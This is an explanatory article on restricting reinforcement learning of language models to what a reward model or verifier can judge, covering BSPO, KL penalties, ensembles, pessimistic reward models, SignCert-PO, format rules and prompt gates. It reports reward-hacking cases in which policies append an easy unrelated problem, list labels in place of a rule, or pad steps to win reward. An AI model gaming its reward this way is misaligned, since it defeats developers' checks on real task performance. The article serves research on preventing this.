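# Keeping reinforcement learning of language models within what the reward model can judge

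## What a reward model covers, and what it means to restrict training to it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to make the models more helpful or better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can read and grade every output of a long training run, so a program or a second trained model grades them. The grades are reliable only on outputs that resemble the grader's training data or on which somebody has checked the grader. Training can push the language model beyond these outputs to ones that score well but are wrong. One remedy is to restrict training so that the language model can earn reward only where the grades have proved reliable.

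### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt is the text that a language model receives, and a response is the text it produces. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A reward model is a trained model that scores responses to prompts, in place of human judgment or a check of correctness. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual way to train one. The starting policy generates two responses to each of many prompts, people mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score.

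A verifier accepts or rejects a response. It may be a program, a trained model, or a language model instructed to act as a judge. Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that some authors also call a reward model a verifier or an evaluator.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples of tasks whose answers a program can check. In one, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box, and a program extracts the number and compares it with 77. In another, the model writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs it on inputs with known outputs. A program can't check an explanation of opportunity cost in this way, because somebody must judge whether the explanation is clear, complete and helpful.

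A training step samples several responses, scores them, and shifts the policy toward those that scored well. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

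The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a probability and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning.

If the verifier accepts one response in a group of eight and rejects the other seven, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted response then has an advantage of about 2.65, and each rejected one about −0.38. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation; dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives 2.47 and −0.35. If the verifier accepts all eight responses, or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of the responses were actually wrong. *Reinforcement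 Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any reward that gives most of a group the same score.

A lone accepted response in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 7.9 with the groups of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. Training therefore reinforces rare accepted responses most strongly, which is desirable when they are correct. But the advantage depends only on rewards, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts is reinforced as strongly as a correct one. Exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, occurs when the measured reward rises through responses that do not do the intended task.

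### Why a reward that passes its test can fail in training

A reward model's test accuracy is an average over the test responses, which usually come from the same source as its training data. Reinforcement learning then changes the source of the responses. Ackermann and colleagues compare the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting policy's responses with the one that best fits them on the current policy's responses. The two are generally the same only at the first update. After that, even unlimited labels on the old responses would not remove the difference, because a reward model that cannot match human judgment everywhere will fit it best where the data lie. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same change as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation.

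Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this drop in accuracy. They sorted the responses a policy produced during a training run by whether they contained any token (a word or word fragment) that the reward model's training data did not support at that point in the text. They then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model ranked the two responses the same way as a stronger "gold" model, which stood in for human judges. The two models agreed 75.91% of the time on supported responses, about as often as on the reward model's test set, but only 58.10% of the time on unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

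How much damage can the shift do? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Its average error on the current policy's responses is then at most $C\varepsilon$, where

$$C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}$$

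and $\chi^2$ measures how far the prompt-response pairs now being scored have moved from those in the training data. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and that a kind of response that made up 1% of the training data comes to make up half of the policy's output. Then $C$ is about 5, and the bound allows an average error of 0.5. This is close to the worst that can really happen. A reward model that is off by a full point on that 1% and perfect elsewhere has a training error of exactly 0.1, and on the new policy it is off by half a point on average. If the policy produces responses that had no chance of appearing in the training data, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

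### A small error that grows

This can go wrong even if the policy discovers nothing new. Suppose that 1% of its responses to some prompt are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and that training only removes the responses the verifier rejects. The share of the remaining responses that are wrong then depends on how often the policy was right before training.

| Correct at the start | Wrong but accepted at the start | Rejected at the start | Wrong at the end |
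|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 19% | 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 4% | 1% | 95% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 0% | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The measured reward reaches its maximum in every row, so a flaw that looks negligible in an audit of the starting policy can come to dominate on hard prompts, where correct responses are scarce.

This picture of training as a filter is an idealization supported by a theorem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the known result that the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the reference model has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. If a verifier gives every response it accepts the same reward, training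 raises the probabilities of the wrong ones and the correct ones by the same factor, so the wrong ones' share of accepted responses doesn't change.

Real training departs from the filter in both directions. Li and colleagues trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, few enough to compute every response's probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. At the start, wrong answers held 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. Training cut that share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at an average of 16.0% over ten runs, a rise within the error. At a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 percentage points. This happens because all prompts share the network's parameters, so training on a prompt where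 an answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on every prompt, and training on one where it is rejected lowers it.

Li and colleagues also show that, even when each prompt has its own parameters, training increases the odds of the more probable of two accepted responses over the less probable one. An accepted wrong response with a probability of 1% would therefore become less likely relative to a single correct answer at 19%, but more likely relative to correct answers spread over hundreds of wordings, each with a probability below 1%.

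Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for growth under idealized, continuous training. Let $q$ be the share of wrong responses among the accepted ones. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most raise the log-probability of correct, wrong-but-accepted and rejected responses. Then $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)^{\top}(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

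The term containing $q$ is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation. The other term is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors wrong-but-accepted responses over correct ones. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the share shrinks.

They also ran GRPO on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The model started from a mixture of 30% correct, 30% wrong-but-accepted and 40% rejected demonstrations. Only filtering out rejected responses would have left it near 50% correct. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.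 Because the hint put an easy shortcut in every prompt, the run shows how large the effect can be, but not how often it gets that large.

### The Atari experiments of 2018

The pattern is older than reinforcement learning of chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari video games without access to the score. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of play under two seconds long. In most experiments, a simulated annotator used the true score to make the comparisons. The reward model received new comparisons throughout training, so it kept learning from the agent's current behavior.

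They then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than its predecessor in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score fell. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When annotators kept supplying labels during training, similar dips in score were temporary, and the annotators could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it.

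Each frozen model had already trained one agent well. Plausibly, its labels covered the route that agent took through the game, and the new agent took a different one. Six of the nine games showed no such collapse, so a frozen reward model does not always fail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda, reprinted the result and named two fallbacks for a reward model that receives unfamiliar inputs: detecting them and deferring to a human, or widening the training data until it includes them.

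### Three things called "support"

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is roughly the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. The literature on training language models applies the word, or the idea, to three different sets that are easy to confuse.

One way to define what a reward model covers is by its training data, as Dai and colleagues do. They model the distribution of the next token in the data and call a token supported if its probability, given the prompt and the text so far, is above zero. A response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

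Coverage can also mean the range of cases that a verifier can decide. A test suite can check whether code returns the right values on the inputs it contains, but not on any others. Moya and colleagues cite a case from inductive reasoning, in which a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example. The verifier accepted this because it could check only whether the labels were right, not whether the response contained a rule. More training data is irrelevant here, since such a verifier may not be trained on any.

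The remaining sense concerns what the policy can produce. Strictly, this is every possible response, because a language model with the standard output layer gives no response a probability of exactly zero, as Ackermann and colleagues note. Researchers therefore count the responses that appear in a limited number of samples. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines "effective rewardable support" as the successful responses likely enough to appear within a fixed sampling budget. It reports that training on mathematics raised one model's average success on an instruction-following test by 6.5 percentage points, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, across the benchmark results it compared, more questions lost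 a verified success through reinforcement learning than gained one.

The three sets can differ. The policy may easily produce a response unlike anything in the reward model's data, which gives it an opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. A response may also closely resemble the data but never be sampled by the policy, in which case its score has no effect on training. Below, "the covered region" means the prompt-response pairs on which someone has established that the reward is accurate. Resemblance to the training data is evidence that a pair belongs in this region, but it is weaker evidence than measuring the reward's accuracy. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the reward model picked the wrong winner about a quarter of the time even on supported responses.

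### Support control

Support control means restricting which prompts or which responses can earn reward, so that training stays in the covered region. If $S$ is that region, the policy trains on a modified reward:

$$r_S(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } (x,y) \in S \\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The phrase is not an established term. Dai and colleagues refer to behavior-supported policies and in-distribution regions, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) uses the term data gates, and other papers use validity filters.

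Tang and colleagues show that their factor $C$ is at most the product of two others, one for how far the prompts have shifted from those in the reward model's data, and one for how far the policy's responses to a given prompt have shifted. This bound is a mathematical reason to treat prompts and responses separately. A prompt gate admits a prompt to training only if the verifier can judge answers to it. A response restriction either denies reward to responses outside the covered region or penalizes them, as behavior-supported optimization does.

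They also fail differently. A prompt that the gate rejects produces no group of responses, so it does not directly change the policy, and a mistaken rejection means only that the policy misses a chance to practice on that prompt. A response that loses its reward stays in its group. If the verifier has accepted another response to the same prompt, the unrewarded response gets a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely, even if it was an unusual and correct solution.

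Developers could draw these boundaries at any time, but support control before reinforcement learning requires them to fix both the restriction and its test before the run begins. A boundary drawn after seeing where a policy went wrong will fit that run but may not fit any other. The test must also use information that the training signal lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that if a verifier accepts every correct response, the complete training record, including every prompt, response, score and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Monitoring the reward therefore cannot reveal whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses.

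A reference check can settle this. It is a more trustworthy measure of correctness that is hidden from training and used only for evaluation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives a clear example. The study built an exact verifier for tasks governed by executable rules, then made seven degraded verifiers by corrupting one stage of the reward calculation in each. It trained a policy against each degraded verifier while the exact verifier scored every response, which showed step by step how the measured reward diverged from the true reward. Few real tasks have an exact verifier, and where one exists there is little reason to train on anything else.

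Some researchers, such as Dai and colleagues, would restrict the policy to responses that the reward model has grounds to judge. Others would widen the reward model's coverage as the policy changes, either by collecting new labels, as in the Atari experiments, or by reweighting the old ones to match the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do. Still others argue that developers can tolerate a good deal of error. Li and colleagues cite supporting work in which verifier noise of up to 20% left validation reward within one point of training without noise.

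## Restricting the responses that can earn reward

During reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too high and to avoid those it scores too low, so the overestimates and underestimates do not average out. If 100 unfamiliar responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring response will look about 2.5 points better than it is, and training will move the policy toward it. Developers can use a test set to estimate the errors on familiar responses, but they have no such estimate for unfamiliar ones, and a frozen reward model never receives the labels that would correct it.

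The strongest reason to keep the policy among responses like those the reward model learned from is that the reward model judges them more accurately. Dai and colleagues measured this gap between supported and unsupported responses, and it held up in two further runs with other random seeds. In those runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% and 75% of pairs with supported responses, and on 62% and 59% of pairs with unsupported ones. Restricting the policy also needs no new labels, because the existing preference data show what kinds of responses the reward model was trained on.

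### Testing coverage token by token

Dai and colleagues built Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) on this idea. BSPO treats each token as a separate decision and applies the test of support described earlier. Token $a$ is covered if $b(a \mid s) > 0$, where $s$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far and $b$ is the next-token probability in the reward model's training data.

Simple counting can't estimate $b$. Most passages of twenty words occur only once in any dataset, so a count would rule out nearly every new response. Dai and colleagues therefore train a language model to estimate it, and they use the reward model itself for this. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the output layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and call the result ScoreLM. Its training loss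 is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log b(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $R$ is the score, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The first term teaches the model to rank responses and the second to predict the tokens in the data, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01. ScoreLM ranked test responses about as accurately as ordinary reward models of the same size.

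Since ScoreLM's estimate of $b$ is never exactly zero, BSPO treats a token as uncovered if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less. When Dai and colleagues tried other thresholds, training also went well at 0.00001 and 0.000001, but the policy improved more slowly at 0.001, which probably excludes some familiar tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably admits unfamiliar ones. They used a gold model to score the results, so a developer without one would have to choose the threshold in some other way.

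A response can also pass the test at every token and still resemble nothing in the data. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) reimplemented BSPO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and printed some of its outputs. Asked for seven iconic locations in Colorado, one policy listed a national park and an airport and otherwise repeated "Denver" and "Colorado". Their gold model gave this answer the lowest score of any method's. Language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability once it has been repeated, so each repetition may well have passed the test. This is one response from one policy, but it shows how a token-level test might miss a failure of the whole response.

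### Giving uncovered tokens the lowest value

BSPO leaves the reward model's scores alone and changes how training estimates the value of each token. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the policy can expect if it writes token $a$ after text $s$ and then continues as usual. Reinforcement learning computes such values with a Bellman operator, a rule that sets the value of a choice to its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The modified rule is

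$$(\mathcal{T}_b Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 applied to later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible total reward. The ordinary rule applies to covered tokens.

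Dai and colleagues prove that applying the rule repeatedly converges to the same values from any starting point. Uncovered tokens end up with $Q_{\min}$. A covered token may at first have less than its ordinary value, because the policy might still write an uncovered token later in the response. But if each update makes the policy choose the highest-valued token, the policy stops writing uncovered tokens, and covered tokens then have their ordinary values. From that point, every update raises the policy's expected reward until the policy is the best one that uses only covered tokens.

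These guarantees assume exact values, exact knowledge of which tokens the data cover, and updates that immediately select the best token after every possible text. They also concern the reward model's score, not the quality of the responses. A policy that converged on a covered response that the reward model overrates would satisfy the theorem, so errors inside the covered region remain. Dai and colleagues leave open what to do when a prompt is so unfamiliar that the reward model cannot judge any response to it.

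The practical version of BSPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the value of the text so far. Whenever the last token is uncovered, BSPO trains this network to output −15, which is lower than any reward in the experiments. Values between −10 and −25 gave similar results.

The policy receives a much smaller penalty than you would expect from this number. PPO computes a token's advantage by blending value estimates from later points in the text, and the value just after the token has a weight of about $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the common choice of 0.95, lowering that value by 15 points lowers the token's advantage by only 0.75. With $\lambda = 1$, the floor would have no direct effect on the token. The theorems describe a much stronger penalty, so the evidence that the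 method works has to come from the experiments.

### One choice among three tokens

Suppose a prompt asks for a color in one word, and the reward model's data never contain "teal" as an answer to such a prompt. The reward model gives "teal" an inflated score.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Covered | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 50% | yes | 2 | 2 |
| blue | 30% | yes | 3 | 3 |
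| teal | 20% | no | 6 | 1 |

The policy's average score is 3.1, so in ordinary training the advantages are −1.1 for "green", −0.1 for "blue" and +2.9 for "teal". Only "teal" becomes more likely, and the policy ends up always answering "teal", which is the worst answer.

With exact values, BSPO replaces the 6 for "teal" with −15. The average falls to −1.1, and the advantages become +3.1 for "green", +4.1 for "blue" and −13.9 for "teal". At first, the policy shifts probability from "teal" to both covered answers. Once "teal" has disappeared, the policy gives "green" 62.5% of the time and "blue" 37.5% of the time, if the two have kept their original odds relative to each other. The average is then 2.375, which gives "green" an advantage of −0.375 and "blue" one of +0.625, so the policy settles on "blue", the best answer.

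Suppose the reward model was right and "teal" does deserve a 6. The calculation doesn't change, because BSPO never uses the score of an uncovered token. The policy still settles on "blue" and loses three points of quality. Further training would not recover them, because the policy receives the same penalty each time it produces "teal".

Whether the restriction helps depends on how often high-scoring unsupported responses are as good as their scores suggest. If "teal" is worth 6 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, its expected quality is $1 + 5p$, and excluding it is the better choice when $p$ is below 40%. The accuracy of about 60% on unsupported responses is not enough to determine whether $p$ is above that threshold, because it is an average over all the unsupported responses in a run, while training favors those with the highest scores, where overestimates are most common.

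### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with a gold model built on Llama3-8B. They used its labels on 30,000 examples to train three smaller reward models, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The five baselines were plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, a version that holds the reward near a preset ceiling, and two ways of combining four reward models.

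With all three reward models, BSPO raised both the measured reward and the gold model's score throughout training. Most of the baselines raised the measured reward while the gold score eventually fell. The version with a ceiling kept the measured reward at the intended level, but the gold score kept changing, so the measured reward alone was not enough to tell when exploitation had begun. Uncovered tokens became much more frequent in the baselines and stayed rare under BSPO. This confirms that the penalty was strong enough to work, but it is weaker evidence about quality because BSPO penalizes uncovered tokens directly.

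BSPO kept its advantage when Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the reward model's training labels, although every method ended with a lower gold score than without the corruption. In another test, they trained a reward model directly on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies' answers with the initial model's. Plain PPO won 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while BSPO won 57.5% and then 61.5%. An ensemble that used the lowest of its members' scores won 53.2% and then 51.8%.

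No people judged the responses in these experiments. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgments are more consistent than human preferences, which may make them easier for a reward model to learn.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting policy

The most common response restriction is older and simpler. For each token, training subtracts from the reward

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

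where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL penalty therefore models only distance from the starting policy. It contains no information about the reward model's training data.

In the color example, a stronger penalty holds back the good change from "green" to "blue" along with the bad change to "teal". By the formula given earlier, the best policy under this penalty answers "teal" 89% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 5$, this falls to 34%, but the policy answers "blue" only 28% of the time, less than at the start. No value of $\beta$ can bring "teal" below its original 20%, because the penalty can never make the highest-scoring answer less likely than it originally was.

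The starting policy is often a fair guide to which responses are covered, since developers commonly collect the reward model's training responses from it. It becomes a less reliable guide as the policy moves away from it. When Dai and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty began to get worse at distances where those trained with BSPO were still improving. A limit on distance from the starting policy either excludes some covered responses or allows some uncovered ones, depending on how tight it is.

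*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes a similar objection, that a token-level penalty restricts the policy more than necessary, and proposes constraining the distribution of responses in the reward model's internal representation instead. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates methods that limit the policy's drift from those that anchor it to supported regions, and notes that weaker optimization does not make an unreliable reward reliable. Limiting drift still has practical value, and developers can combine both approaches, as the published BSPO algorithm does by including a KL penalty.

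### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

An ensemble of reward models can help detect responses that the preference data don't cover, without modeling the data directly. Developers train several reward models on the same preferences but with different random seeds. The models should give similar scores where the data determine the answer, and their scores may differ elsewhere. Developers can then use the lowest score as the reward, or the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Both methods can also lower the rewards for covered responses, because the models' scores never match perfectly.

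If four reward models give "teal" scores of 6, 6, 5.5 and 2, the ensemble uses the lowest score, 2, and "blue" wins with its 3. If the last model gives "teal" a 5 instead, "teal" wins. An ensemble protects against errors that its members do not share. Models that start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences may well share many errors, which Dai and colleagues give as the reason ensembles of four failed in their main experiment.

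A pessimistic reward model builds the caution into the scores themselves. In Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, the procedure starts from an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, the starting policy writes 64 responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. An update then lowers the average score of these winners relative to that of a reference policy's responses, while a second term keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded preferences:

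$$\min_r \;\big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \kappa\, L(r)$$

Here $V_r$ is the average score under reward model $r$, $\pi_r$ is the policy that picks the best of 64 responses according to $r$, $L$ is the error in predicting the preferences, and $\kappa$ is a weight. Lowering a high score would increase $L$ where the data strongly support that score, but would increase it little elsewhere. This approach models the covered region only implicitly, and it produces no list of covered responses to inspect.

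Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any other best-of-64 policy, but only among policies that the data cover. The bound on the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labeled comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

In one experiment, researchers trained policies on a summarization task, with and without a KL penalty, and used a language model to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

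| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A policy with a KL divergence of 114 did as well as one with a divergence of 9, so a large divergence doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting the reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the KL penalty helped by keeping the policy away from particular responses it would have reached by moving further. But the pessimistic reward model gained only 0.6 points over the ordinary one with its penalty, so the extra freedom to move helped little on this task. The theorem doesn't explain the result, because choosing the best of 64 samples can move a policy only about 3.2 units of KL divergence from the one it samples, and PPO went far beyond that. All the policies and reward models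 had about one billion parameters.

### Discounting responses whose scores are fragile

Developers who use somebody else's reward model often lack its training data, which rules out both BSPO and pessimistic fine-tuning. Ono and colleagues propose a method for this case, called Sign-Certified Policy Optimization or SignCert-PO. It works with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. SignCert-PO measures how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, and with it the direction of the update:

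$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the size of the advantage. In the denominator, $h_j$ is the vector that represents the response just before the last layer, and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average. Training then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, with $\varepsilon$ chosen so that a fixed share of each batch has $\Delta_j$ below $\varepsilon$. Responses in that share get a negative weight, which reverses the direction of their update.

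SignCert-PO measures how sensitive a score is, and a reward model's score can be insensitive but wrong. It does not model the covered region or distance from the starting policy. If a group contains one answer of each color, the advantages are about −1.67 for "green", −0.67 for "blue" and +2.33 for "teal". If all three representations are equally far from the average, "teal" counts as the most trustworthy. It would count as less trustworthy than "blue" only if its representation were more than 3.5 times as far from the average.

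Ono and colleagues also derive a version that uses the reward model's training data to measure uncertainty, giving less weight to changes that the data rule out. This version would reflect coverage, but it needs the data that SignCert-PO was meant to work without. An earlier method, AdvPO, also uses the training data to estimate how uncertain each score is, and it optimizes the policy against a pessimistic reward.

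Their comparison of the methods is a useful check on BSPO because it comes from another group. The figures are the percentages of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference response. The first four columns cover summarization, and the last two cover AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

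| Method | Pythia 1 | Qwen 1.5 | Pythia 2.8 | Qwen 3 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
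| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

BSPO beat Dr.GRPO in four of the six settings and had the best result of any method in one. But on AlpacaFarm it left the policy worse than before training, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported steady improvement on the same dataset. It also did much worse than Dr.GRPO with the two larger models on summarization. Perhaps the reward models in those two settings were reliable well beyond the familiar responses, so the restriction excluded good ones. However, BSPO had only one run in each of the last four settings, and it is hard to be sure that the reimplementation was faithful.

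Every method's win rate is somewhat inflated, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts. Another test suggests why SignCert-PO did well. With the smallest model, a version that used only the size of the advantage and ignored the representations reached 54.3%, most of the way from 21.0% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from discounting responses that the reward model scored close to average, where small errors can flip the sign of the advantage, and much less came from detecting unusual responses.

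SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. With the smallest model and a weak penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At penalties of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO improved on Dr.GRPO with the same penalty. Ono and colleagues describe the KL penalty as controlling how far the policy moves, and SignCert-PO as controlling which directions it moves in.

### Rules about the form of a response

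Sometimes developers can describe part of the covered region in plain terms. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a language model to verify solutions to mathematics problems step by step and then used its verdicts as rewards. The verifier had learned from single solutions to single problems. Their rule required a response to have exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A response that broke the rule earned zero, whatever the verdict:

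$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot \text{verdict}$$

Without the rule, policies learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The verifier judged the appended problem and accepted the response. With the two verifiers that checked individual steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A verifier that judged only the final answer worked until about step 400 and then failed as well. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001.

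With the rule restricting which responses could earn reward, training with the best verifier raised the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on the known correct answers. Without the rule, the same verifier was useless for training.

A format rule excludes one kind of response that the verifier has not learned to judge, regardless of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The rule takes little compute to check, and developers can write it before training starts. However, it excludes only the kinds of response they anticipated.

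Rahman and colleagues added a bonus for the share of steps that the verifier marked correct. The format rule still applied, but policies began to split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. When another reward formula divided the credit among the steps, policies packed the whole solution into a single step.

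## Restricting the prompts used in training

For some prompts, the verifier has no reliable answer to compare responses with, so no rule about responses can help. Suppose a prompt asks for the output of a Python program that prints the first element of a set of two words. Python can order the set differently each time it starts, so the program has no single correct output. If the verifier ran the program once and stored the result, it will reject valid answers about half the time. Penalizing unfamiliar tokens or badly formatted answers doesn't fix this, but a prompt gate would keep the prompt out of training.

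GRPO updates the policy on such a prompt as strongly as on any other, because the advantages depend only on the rewards. If the verdicts are random, the updates tend to cancel out and the prompt mainly wastes computation. But if the verdicts depend on something other than correctness, such as length or a confident tone, the updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction. The effect can then spread through the shared parameters to prompts that the verifier judges well.

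Restricting prompts also takes little work when the set of prompts is fixed, because developers check each prompt only once, before training. Restricting responses requires checking every response in the run. People can also read a sample of the admitted and rejected prompts and correct the selection rule if they find mistakes.

The main drawback of restricting prompts is lost training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a pool of 8,967 prompts whose answers a verifier can check reliably and 16,287 that need softer judgment, such as requests for proofs. Keeping only the reliably checkable prompts would have discarded 64% of the pool. The developers wanted a model that writes rigorous proofs, so they kept both groups and planned a different kind of reward for the proofs.

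A policy can still learn to exploit the reward model on prompts that a gate admits. The policies described above that learned to append an easy second problem were training on ordinary mathematics problems with known answers, which any sensible gate would have admitted.

### A prompt gate step by step

The procedure below combines checks that different research groups use.

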